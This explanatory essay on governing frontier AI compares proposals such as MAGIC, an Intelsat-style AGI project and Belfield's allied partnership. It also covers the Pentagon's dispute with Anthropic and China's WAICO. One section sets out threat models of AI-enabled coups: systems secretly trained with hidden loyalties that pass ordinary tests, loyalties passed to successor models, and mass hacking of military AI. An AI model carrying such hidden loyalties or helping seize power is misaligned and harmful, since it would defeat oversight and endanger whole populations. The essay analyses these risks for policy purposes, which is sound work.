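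Trump also announced a board to oversee the field, but named no members at the signing. A stronger rule is now most likely to come from Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders have joined the calls for legislation but may find the White House unreceptive. If Trump vetoed a bill like the one Amodei proposes, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him.

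## What if one international body held the only advanced AI?

Every plan described so far leaves several companies building frontier models and has an outside body judge them. Under a more centralised design, states would build the most advanced AI together in one project and stop everyone else from building anything comparable. Baruch proposed much the same for atomic energy in 1946. Proposals for AI usually aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI). People use the term loosely, but *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, defines it as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, more cheaply than they can.

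### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed giving one facility the sole right to train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They think that testing a finished model comes too late, because a system might gain dangerous abilities during training. MAGIC's staff would watch each training run and could stop it.

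Governments that signed the treaty would order cloud companies to refuse training runs above the limit and check that other signatories were doing the same. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to need little new monitoring at home, since cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. Members would also keep a directory of AI chips and refuse chips, designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The limit would fall over time as training methods improved. Systems built for one job, such as reading medical scans or spotting fraud, would stay legal everywhere.

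Inside the facility, researchers would start with models about as capable as those already in use (GPT-4, when the paper came out) and try to build versions they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The paper concedes there is little evidence so far for these safer designs. The world's only advanced laboratory might therefore spend years without producing anything more capable than the models companies were selling before the ban.

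Members would jointly support the project, supply experts and enforce the ban. In return, they would share its output "equitably". The first output would be scientific results from specialised systems, perhaps new medicines, and sharing these results with another country would cost almost nothing. If MAGIC later judged its general systems safe, member states could use them and divide the economic gains.

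That division would be much harder, because money given to one member is not available to another. The paper has no formula for it or for dividing the costs, and "equitably" could mean equal shares per country, shares by population or shares by need. Hausenloy and colleagues also say they do not address whether the ban is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it. They imagine national bans in the United States and a few other countries growing into a treaty. A later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), keeps the international ban but drops the joint laboratory, so there would be no shared system for anyone to use. Its executive council would start with the United States and China as its only members, so neither could be outvoted.

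Suppose chemists at the public university in Velmora, the invented country from the earlier example, want to use MAGIC's system to design a drug against a parasite that infects farm workers. No large company is working on such a drug because the patients are poor. Velmora has not signed the treaty.

The chemists could not send the system a request, because MAGIC would keep it off the internet. If MAGIC's own researchers found a drug, the finding would go to members. Velmora would also have trouble importing advanced chips to do the work itself. It would give up little by joining, since nobody in Velmora trains large models, and the proposal calls for as many members as possible. Even if Velmora joined, the university would receive results but could not use the system, and the proposal includes no way for a member to ask MAGIC to work on a particular disease.

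### Sharing without a ban

Other designs would pool money and expertise but leave companies free to compete. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and industry. It is based partly on Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poor countries. The Collaborative could buy access to AI models from developers, or pay for new ones that work in neglected languages, and then offer them at prices poorer users could afford. Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, which might be one of the Collaborative's suppliers.

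The chemists in Velmora are exactly the people the Collaborative would serve, but their request is awkward because drug design is dual-use. Ho and colleagues admit that it may be hard to spread powerful general systems without spreading dangerous ones, and that the Collaborative might have to exclude some states or require them to accept safety rules first. They are also unsure whether it would do more good than other spending on development. A university that lacks reliable power, laboratory equipment or trained staff would gain little from a cheap account.

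A brief by Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle (Public AI, 2025) proposes an "Airbus for AI", named after the aircraft maker that European governments built up to compete with Boeing. Its laboratory would train open-source base models and give them away (Taipei Times, 2025). The Velmoran chemists could download one, adapt it to their work and keep it whatever happened between governments. They would need their own compute, and the model might be weaker than the best American ones.

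Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that European countries have agreed to set up a project of this general kind, the European Future AI Lab, with more than €1 billion to start and a planned opening in the second quarter of 2027. Belfield's estimate for the data centre needed for a frontier training run in 2030 is far higher, at hundreds of billions of dollars. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the whole range of AI technology. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* accepts the gap and recommends that such countries pool their early training runs, then bet on research that does not depend on matching their rivals' scale, such as making AI reliable enough for high-value industries.

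### An American project with allies

Belfield's chip agreement was one part of a larger plan, which ends in a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. They would train frontier models together, probably in data centres in the United States. Belfield compares this partnership to the Joint Strike Fighter, the programme that built the F-35 warplane. He rejects the usual comparison with CERN because frontier AI has far more military uses than particle physics. The United States led the fighter programme, allies shared the cost, and the size of a country's contribution helped to decide how much technology it got and how soon. Belfield also notes that the programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

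The partnership would get its near-monopoly by buying the newest chips first, rather than through a ban. Chipmakers might eventually sell those chips only to the partnership for a set period. Other developers could buy them later, and could build smaller models or products based on the partnership's models. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after consulting its allies, who could object or leave but would probably have no vote.

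He describes two ways to provide the finished model. People in participating countries could all use one central service. Or the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access there. Inspectors would have to monitor the licence holders for copying, much as the IAEA monitors nuclear fuel.

Neither route covers Velmora. In a footnote, Belfield leaves the question of access for poorer countries to further research and suggests that they might bargain for it, because misuse of AI on their territory could endanger rich countries too. The chemists' practical option would be to find a partner university in a member country and hope that its licence allowed the work.

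### Shares and votes on the Intelsat model

Forethought's 2026 plan sets out the ownership and voting that the other proposals leave vague. It copies Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone in the 1960s, but wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States held 60.1% of the votes, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members, so it could not make them without some allied support.

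American dominance did not last. New agreements in 1973 capped the US share of Intelsat at 40%, and rival networks soon took some of its business. Its members privatised it in 2001.

The AGI version would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. Members would agree to get the project's approval before training any model outside it with more than 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The project would hire one or more companies to build the system.

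| Shareholder | Share of the project | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population | 10% | Yes |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% | Countries only |

Most questions need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company builds the system, what limits apply to its behaviour, when to release a model, and whether an outside country is in good standing. To pass one, the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight founders, and any four founders could block it.

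The draft treaty attached to the plan is weaker, because it keeps the two-thirds vote but omits the founders' separate agreement. The United States could win a major decision with the votes of countries that had bought shares, even if every other founder objected. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares were counted, the United States would hold 67.5%, just over two-thirds, and might not need any other country's votes.

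Velmora's university does better here than under MAGIC or Belfield's partnership. A non-member is in good standing if it has not trained a model above the limit without permission or attacked a member, including by hacking. Velmora qualifies, although it has no AI regulator and would fail the tests of Altman's forum. Its chemists could buy cheap, restricted access to the models that the project chose to offer, but a filter like Fable's could block the chemistry they need. They could appeal only to their own government, which would have little influence over the project. If 190 countries were in good standing and Velmora had 50 million people, its share would be about 0.06%, and a seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment.

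Forethought is tentative about this proposal and does not plan to develop it further. Intelsat is a hopeful precedent, but some of the reasons for American generosity do not apply to AI. The satellites were useless without ground stations in other countries, so those countries had to agree. An AI service needs no such permission from Velmora. America's allies do have more leverage than they had in the 1960s, because they help make chips.

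The promise to renegotiate is also less reassuring for AGI than it was for satellites. The plan's terms would expire five years after AGI arrives or in 2045, whichever comes first. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that the first project to build AGI could gain so large a lead that it became a world government in practice. A project that powerful could refuse to renegotiate.

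| Design | Could others train frontier models? | Who could use the finished system in member countries | Who could use it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | No | The project's staff; governments get results, and perhaps safe general systems later | Nobody |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Yes | Governments, local firms and the public, with priority for underserved groups | Depends on the conditions it sets |
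| Airbus for AI | Yes | Anyone | Anyone |
| Belfield's partnership | Yes, but with older chips | Governments, licensed firms, and the public through a controlled service | Undecided |
| Intelsat for AGI | Only with the project's approval | Governments, firms and the public, once the project releases a model | Buyers in countries in good standing, through a restricted service |

### One holder or several?

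The main argument for a single body is that it would have no competitors to race against. A company that pauses to fix a safety problem may lose customers to one that doesn't, while a monopoly could pause for months without that risk. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of concentrated power, acknowledges that separate projects may find it harder to maintain high safety standards.

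Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging the Western projects would help less than it seems. Regulation could slow all the Western companies together, and competition sometimes improves safety, because rivals examine one another's systems and want to look more responsible. A Western monopoly might also worsen the race with China, which could respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal the Western model. A version of MAGIC that included China would avoid that and do the most to end the race, but it is also the version governments are least likely to build. Belfield calls a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable.

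The arguments about leaks are more evenly balanced. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and a government could protect it as it protects weapons laboratories. Belfield doubts that companies would accept such conditions on their own, since staff might have to work in windowless rooms, report their foreign travel and submit to checks on their private lives. But a single project would also be a more valuable target and would attract more determined thieves, and if it grew large enough, it would have as many employees and buildings to guard as several smaller ones. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but Soviet spies infiltrated it. A government could also impose strict security on the handful of companies at the frontier without merging them.

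The strongest objections concern power. Whoever took control of the only project, whether a foreign army, the host government or a group of officials within it, would have the only advanced AI. Forethought's 2026 plan would guard against this by putting half the data centres outside the United States, giving the leaders of every founding country access to a kill switch and, "if technically feasible", splitting the encrypted weights so that no country could unlock them without two-thirds of the founders. A kill switch would help only if the allies noticed a takeover before the host disabled the switch. In a 2024 note, Forethought found no plan robust enough to stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

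People who lost access to Fable 5 in June could try another developer's model. Under a monopoly, users would have no comparable model to switch to, and a wrong refusal, a price rise or a long breakdown would affect everybody. A monopoly would also have less reason to sell its best system, since no competitor would take the customers it turned away.

Supporters can answer that the project could build one model and let many companies adapt it and compete for customers. The chemists in Velmora could then try a second supplier if the first refused them. Forethought agrees that this would help, but points out that the competition would last only as long as the project allowed it, whereas separate developers have to sell their models to survive. Its best guess in 2024 was that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, though it called the question very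 uncertain. That view is better supported for now, because the benefits of a monopoly depend on nearly every capable state joining, while power would be concentrated as soon as the project had the only system.

*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* suggests spreading ownership instead. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules, and investors around the world could buy their shares. The proposal has the practical advantage of starting from existing companies. Velmora's pension funds could profit from AGI this way, but shareholders have no special right to use a company's product, so the university would still be an ordinary customer.

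## Would governments keep access that ordinary people lose?

If one project held the only advanced AI, the governments that ran it would decide what everyone else could use. A weaker form of the same worry applies to any control of access, even if several companies go on building frontier models. The worry rests on four claims:

1. States write the rules on who may use the strongest AI.
2. States exempt their own armed forces and security agencies from those rules.
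3. People with more capable AI gain power over people with less capable AI.
4. Citizens therefore lose the means to resist their government, or to compete with the companies it favours.

If all four claims are true, rules meant to protect people would leave them weaker against their own governments. The argument also requires that the rules keep citizens from using the same models as the army, because otherwise exempting the army would give it no advantage over them.

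States only partly write the rules so far, because developers still choose most of their own customers. But according to Mondaq (2026), a site that carries law firms' analysis, the US government in mid-2026 was seeking "unfettered access to and control over AI" for its own use while curtailing access abroad. Governments would also set up most of the international bodies proposed so far, so creating one would give them more control over the rules.

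### The exemptions in the texts

A national security exemption frees military or security bodies from rules that bind everyone else. Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption also covers private contractors doing such work. Recent amendments changed other parts of the article but not this clause.

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, an introductory passage that explains the law, limits the exemption. Suppose the maker of Heron, the invented model from the waterworks example, sells a system built on it to European businesses, and a defence ministry uses the same system to choose targets. The Act governs the sale to businesses but not the targeting. If the police then borrowed the ministry's system to look for a burglar, they would have to make it comply, because the Act covers law enforcement and public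 security.

The recital justifies the exemption partly by the EU's treaties, which leave national security to each member state. That weakens the charge that governments just excused themselves, since national parliaments can still regulate their own intelligence agencies. The scope of the exemption is also uncertain. Legal scholars writing on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, argue that it may be narrowed by other laws, future court rulings and the difficulty of separating national security from public security. That difficulty could also help a government pass off police work as national security.

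A second European text, by contrast, starts with duties for governments. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature in September 2024. Each party must apply the treaty's rules to its public authorities but has more choice about how to deal with private companies. However, a party need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and national defence is entirely outside its scope.

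Activities exempted under the security clause must still respect human rights law and the country's democratic institutions, but the clause does not assign anyone to check that they do. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law told SecurityWeek that the treaty was so "fraught with caveats" that she doubted anyone could enforce it effectively.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly conference on governing AI, both "limited to the non-military domain". Neither can set binding rules, so the limit does not exempt armies from any, though it does keep military AI out of the panel's annual report. A separate resolution, the General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, but it created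 no comparable panel.

States therefore exempt themselves, most completely for defence and much less for policing. But none of these three texts removes citizens' access to a model. The exemptions would matter more if a later body denied the public access to models and copied these clauses. The certification plan by Trager and colleagues already has a similar exemption.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

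A government exempt from the law may still have to obey its supplier's terms. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to get rid of Anthropic's terms. The department had used Anthropic's Claude for military work since 2024, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic had loosened its conditions for national security customers but kept two bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

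Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Hegseth replied the next day in a public post, reproduced in Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026). He demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He ordered the department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets officials shut a company out of defence contracts over dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also required Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months. Notice & Comment,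 a blog on administrative law, points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but instead used a rarely invoked law.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California found the designation under one law invalid, and also an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

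According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Washington judges accepted that Anthropic probably meant well but held that its motives were irrelevant, because the law concerns what a supplier does. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court interpreted unclear wording in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The court also counted Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency as evidence. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

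The same court had earlier declined to suspend the label while it heard the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

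A serious argument for Hegseth's position is that voters choose the president and can remove him, while nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei. Supporters can also argue that a company that makes aircraft does not approve each mission. NTD reports that the department says it does not intend to use Claude for either of the banned purposes. But "lawful" is a limit that the state sets for itself. Officials are the first to decide whether a secret programme is legal, and courts may never see it. Without Anthropic's terms, the military would have had a model limited only by its own reading of the law, while the public kept a version with filters.

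Even so, the dispute is awkward evidence for the worry that governments would keep access that ordinary people lose, because the department gave up a frontier model that companies and ordinary subscribers could still use. Other parts of the federal government kept the right to buy from Anthropic, though. A state that can choose among several suppliers may not suffer much from losing one, and Hegseth promised a move to "a better and more patriotic service".

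### What a head start is worth

Whether more capable AI gives a government power depends partly on how far ahead of the public the government gets. Suppose that AI's capability doubles every T months and that officials always receive a new model L months before the public. Officials then have today what the public will have in L months, so their AI is 2^(L/T) times as capable as the public's. This ratio stays the same as long as L and T do.

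Capability here means the longest software job that a model can usually finish, measured by how long the job would take a skilled person. The doubling times in the table are hypothetical, with four months as the main case and a faster and a slower rate for comparison.

| Doubling time (T) | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.41 times | 8 times | 64 times |
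| 4 months | 1.19 times | 2.83 times | 8 times |
| 8 months | 1.09 times | 1.68 times | 2.83 times |

Suppose that the public's model can finish an eight-hour job, and that the length of job models can finish doubles every four months. Officials with a one-month lead would have a model that can finish a job of about nine and a half hours. A six-month lead would raise that to about 23 hours, and a one-year lead to 64. If the one-year lead continued, then twelve months later citizens would be much better off, with a model that could finish the 64-hour job, but officials would have one that could finish a 512-hour job, still eight times as long.

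Washington's June order allows at most 30 days of early access, which by this measure is a lead of about 19% and not much of a threat to anyone. A government that kept a model like Mythos Preview to itself and its contractors for the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected rivals to need to catch up would be roughly three to eight times ahead. The advantage would also grow under the same rules if progress sped up. If AI starts to do much of the work of AI research and the doubling time falls from four months to two, a year's lead goes from a factor of 8 to a factor of 64.

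The calculation assumes that the public eventually gets the same model, so it doesn't cover abilities that companies block for the public, such as the advanced hacking that OpenAI reserves for approved users. That gap lasts until the company changes the safeguards.

Eight times the capability also doesn't mean eight times the power. Governments have always had more force than their citizens, and for some purposes they don't need a better model. Reading everyone's messages used to take more analysts than any agency could hire. An AI model well behind the frontier could now do much of that reading, if the agency had the messages, the compute and permission. Giving the public an equally good model would not protect anybody's messages. For surveillance, at least, limits on what the state may do matter more than how far ahead its models are.

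### Seizing power with fewer people

Anyone who has wanted to overthrow a government has needed many people to help, or at least to stand aside. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can lose the paperwork. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examined, in a 2025 paper for Forethought, how a small group could use AI to seize power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, published by a non-profit that gives career advice, covers the same danger and describes three ways for someone to gain control of enough military AI to stage a coup:

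- Officials have the systems trained to obey a head of state, or another official, rather than the law.
- Someone secretly trains the systems to serve a person or small group, so that they pass ordinary tests but act for that group when it matters.
- A company or country with a large lead in hacking breaks into many military systems at once, and either disables them or uses them.

Exclusive access makes secret loyalties in AI systems harder to find. If only the builders have the strongest models, outside auditors have to look for these loyalties with weaker ones. AI systems that help train their successors could also pass the loyalties on, eventually to systems that an army has already bought.

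The group might not need many machines. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. But it adds that mature democracies almost never have coups, and it hopes armed forces will insist on safeguards before they rely on autonomous weapons. Leaders who distrusted their own AI would also hesitate, because it might turn on them. Nobody has yet seized a country this way, and the argument that someone could depends on reasoning about systems that do not exist, so estimates of the probability deserve little weight.

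The research gives reason to worry about more than presidents, since company executives and foreign governments could follow some of these routes too. A president who tried would be acting against most of the state, including judges, legislators and generals who had no better AI than other citizens. The danger comes from a few people having the strongest systems with no one able to check them, whether or not those people hold public office.

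80,000 Hours lists training AI to follow the law among the possible safeguards against a coup. A system trained that way must be able to refuse an unlawful order from the person in charge. In the Pentagon's case, the appeals court treated Claude's refusals as a risk to military operations, and a model that stops working in the middle of a battle could cost lives. But a department that insists on a model that never refuses gives up this safeguard, even if it has no bad intentions now.

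### Governments that need their citizens less

Ordinary people might also lose power gradually, without a coup. Democratic governments have selfish as well as moral reasons to look after their people. Healthy, educated workers produce more and pay more tax, and contented people are less likely to rebel. 80,000 Hours argues that automation could remove the selfish reasons. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, a government would lose little by neglecting everyone else. Strikes would have no effect, because workers would have no valuable labour to withhold.

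Elections would still take place, but events might move too fast for a vote every few years to make much difference. People might also rely on AI advisers that slightly favoured the companies that built them. In the article's fictional example, set in the 2030s, the US government merges all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives to stay ahead of China. One company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. Most citizens have only limited consumer versions of the AI, which persuade them that the arrangement serves the nation.

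Oil offers a rough comparison. Governments that live on oil money depend less on their taxpayers, and many of them are autocratic. Norway, however, was a stable democracy with a capable state before it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from. But the comparison is only partly reassuring, because Norwegians still do most of their country's work and could refuse to do it, whereas advanced AI might leave a government less dependent on its citizens' work.

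The timing is very uncertain. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance of it automating all occupations by 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, so the 69-year gap suggests that respondents had no firm view. The survey also predates the models of 2026. No government yet gets most of its revenue from AI companies, so the claim is wrong about the present, but it is a reason to settle the rules while citizens still have bargaining power.

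### What a filtered model leaves out

The claim that citizens would lose the means to resist or compete looks weakest if they can still use a frontier model with some subjects blocked, such as attacking networks or making viruses. Holding a government to account mostly doesn't require help with those subjects. A reporter can use the public version of Heron to search 100,000 pages of council records for suspicious contracts, and a tenants' group can use it to draft a legal complaint. A small business can use it to write software that competes with a government contractor's.

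An important exception arises if the reporter thinks the state has put spyware on her phone. Finding it means analysing malicious software, which requires the verified version in the Heron example. She could apply for access, but developers tend to approve organisations that defend networks, and in late June the Commerce Department approved companies and federal agencies. If the government helps choose trusted partners, her request would go to the people she is investigating.

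A filter therefore protects most political and economic activity, but not people's ability to check the state's use of hacking tools. The protection also depends on the list of blocked subjects staying short. If a governing body added "sensitive infrastructure" or "public order" to the list, the tenants and the reporter could lose help they have today.

### The case for keeping some abilities from the public

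Equal access has risks too. If a weapon is cheap to make and hard to defend against, a single malicious user can do enormous harm, and each additional user raises the chance that there is one. On this view, a state monopoly is bad but still better than equal access. The case for withholding help is stronger for biological viruses than for finding software flaws. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, so giving defenders good models may keep them ahead of attackers, but a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute.

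Supporters of central control can also argue that a monopoly on the most dangerous AI abilities need not make people poor. AI might produce so much wealth that those in charge could give everyone a comfortable life at little cost to themselves. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously but is not convinced, because the comfort would last only as long as those in charge chose to provide it.

Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on AI safety, accepts that the risks are real but argues that "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence", whether the party is a government, a safety-minded company or the AI itself. There really were Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and the NSA really was dealing with terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there, yet in hindsight the author thinks the loss of freedom was not worth it. These examples are a good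 warning about how governments use threats, but an engineered epidemic could do far more harm than a spy ring, so they do not settle how to treat the worst cases.

If governments had no role, companies, not citizens, would control access, as Anthropic did when it chose who got Mythos Preview. A customer can leave a company more easily than a citizen can leave a country, and companies have no police. But voters can remove a government, and a court can order it to explain itself. 80,000 Hours warns that stricter government oversight might make it harder for executives to seize power and easier for officials to do so. That seems right, and it is a reason not to let either companies or governments decide alone who gets access.

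### June 2026 as evidence

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June partly supports the worry. Mondaq reports that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and calls the suspension the first use of export controls to restrict foreigners' access to frontier AI models. Mythos 5 returned for approved companies and agencies five days before Fable 5 returned for the public. With a doubling time of four months, growth over five days is about 3%. The difference in who was allowed to use the models was much larger and has lasted, since Mythos has never gone on general sale.

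Other facts indicate that the US government was not trying to keep frontier AI from its own people. Americans lost access to the models only as a side effect of an order against foreigners, and parts of the NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos 5 too. The public got its model back within three weeks, partly because a company with paying customers worked to restore it.

The next suspension might be more selective. According to Mondaq, Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, which could let it cut off only foreigners next time. Americans would then have little reason to object, and the foreigners who lost access could not vote in American elections. Access may therefore differ less between a state and its own citizens than between citizens of different countries. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued over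 the access its Canadian teams lost.

### Designs that would narrow the gap

The simplest remedy is a time limit on exclusive access. If an agency or a group of trusted partners got a model early, that access would stop being exclusive on a fixed date unless officials renewed the arrangement and published their reasons. The June order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have a model before the public does.

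A limit in days becomes less strict as AI improves faster, so the law could cap officials' lead instead. To keep that lead from exceeding a factor of r, the exclusive period must be no longer than T × log₂(r), where T is the doubling time. With a cap of 1.25, that allows about 39 days if the doubling time is four months and about 20 if it is two. An independent body would have to measure T, and developers and agencies would argue about the method, but even a rough yearly estimate would be better than a number fixed in 2026.

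Time limits don't suit abilities that stay dangerous, such as help with designing viruses. For these, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the model among several trusted groups, including legislatures and auditors, so that no single group has much stronger AI than the others. A parliamentary committee with the same version as the intelligence service could test the service's claims about the model. To cover the reporter with the infected phone, the groups would also need to include universities, defence lawyers and press organisations, and someone other than the security agencies would have to choose them.

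Neither remedy would stop a government from misusing a model that everyone had. Preventing that requires rules on the state's conduct, and a company's contract is a weak place to put them. The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's two bans by removing Anthropic. If Congress wrote the same bans into law, they would bind the department whichever company it bought from. This would also address Hegseth's complaint that unelected executives were making military policy.

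An international agreement could do something similar by narrowing the usual exemption for security and defence. The Council of Europe's security clause is a better starting point than its blanket exclusion of defence, because the clause keeps human rights law in place. The agreement would need an inspector with security clearance who could see secret uses and report to a court or parliament. It could also require two separate authorities to approve the most serious uses of military AI, and outside specialists to check military AI systems for hidden loyalties before the armed forces adopt them.

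People in power could repeal or ignore such rules, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges about its own proposals. It therefore also proposes steps that are harder to reverse, such as building data centres in democracies outside the United States. A government that took control of its own country's AI would then still face other governments that could run equally strong models.

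## Which countries and companies would benefit?

The countries that build frontier models would gain most from nearly every body proposed so far, because they would help write its rules and could keep using their own models whatever it decided. Other countries' gains would depend on what members could use and who could revoke that access, and few proposals settle either point. Which companies would benefit depends largely on which are already leading when the rules take effect.

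### The United States and China

A US-led body would give Washington a more respectable version of the power it used against Anthropic in June, because other members would back its refusals. American developers would gain steadier foreign sales. In return, Washington would have to justify exclusions to its partners and perhaps let them judge American law.

So far Washington has organised its partners around supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the United States in a declaration announced on 15 November. All of them take part in Pax Silica, a group that Washington launched in December 2025 to reduce reliance on suppliers who could use it as leverage. The signatories promised to work together against the theft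 and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power and computer networks that AI depends on. VOA's account mentions no right to use American models in return, so the partners would help protect the American lead without any guarantee of sharing in it.

China has set up a formal organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement creating it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by November the organisation had 38 founding members. The Business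 Times' *Waico* reports that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The draft that Kazakhstan published for public comment limits WAICO to civilian work, according to Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source development. None of these functions would let WAICO license a model or refuse a user. The agreement allows countries to take part without conditions based on their values or system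 of government, according to Developing Telecoms.

It is unclear how members will vote, since neither the RCC's summary nor the one in Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* mentions a voting rule. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), wrote in August that little was known about how the organisation would work or who would fund it. Even with one vote per country, China would have unusual influence because it proposed the organisation, hosts the headquarters, keeps the treaty's official copies and has pledged training and equipment that other members want.

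WAICO is still being set up. On 6 November, China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing it (NPC Standing Committee, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). China was the first state to do so, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026). Klerk.ru says that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but Russia's decree accepting it came into force on the same day, so the date may apply only to Russia.

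Blablová expects WAICO to benefit China mainly by widening its circle of partners, winning support for its positions at the UN and opening markets for Chinese AI, more than by setting rules directly. She thinks Chinese standards may spread through the installation of Chinese models rather than through signed agreements. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, who worries about the content of those standards, argues that China's idea of "cyber sovereignty" means deferring to each state's control of information. He argues that WAICO could make this approach seem normal to officials who then promote it elsewhere.

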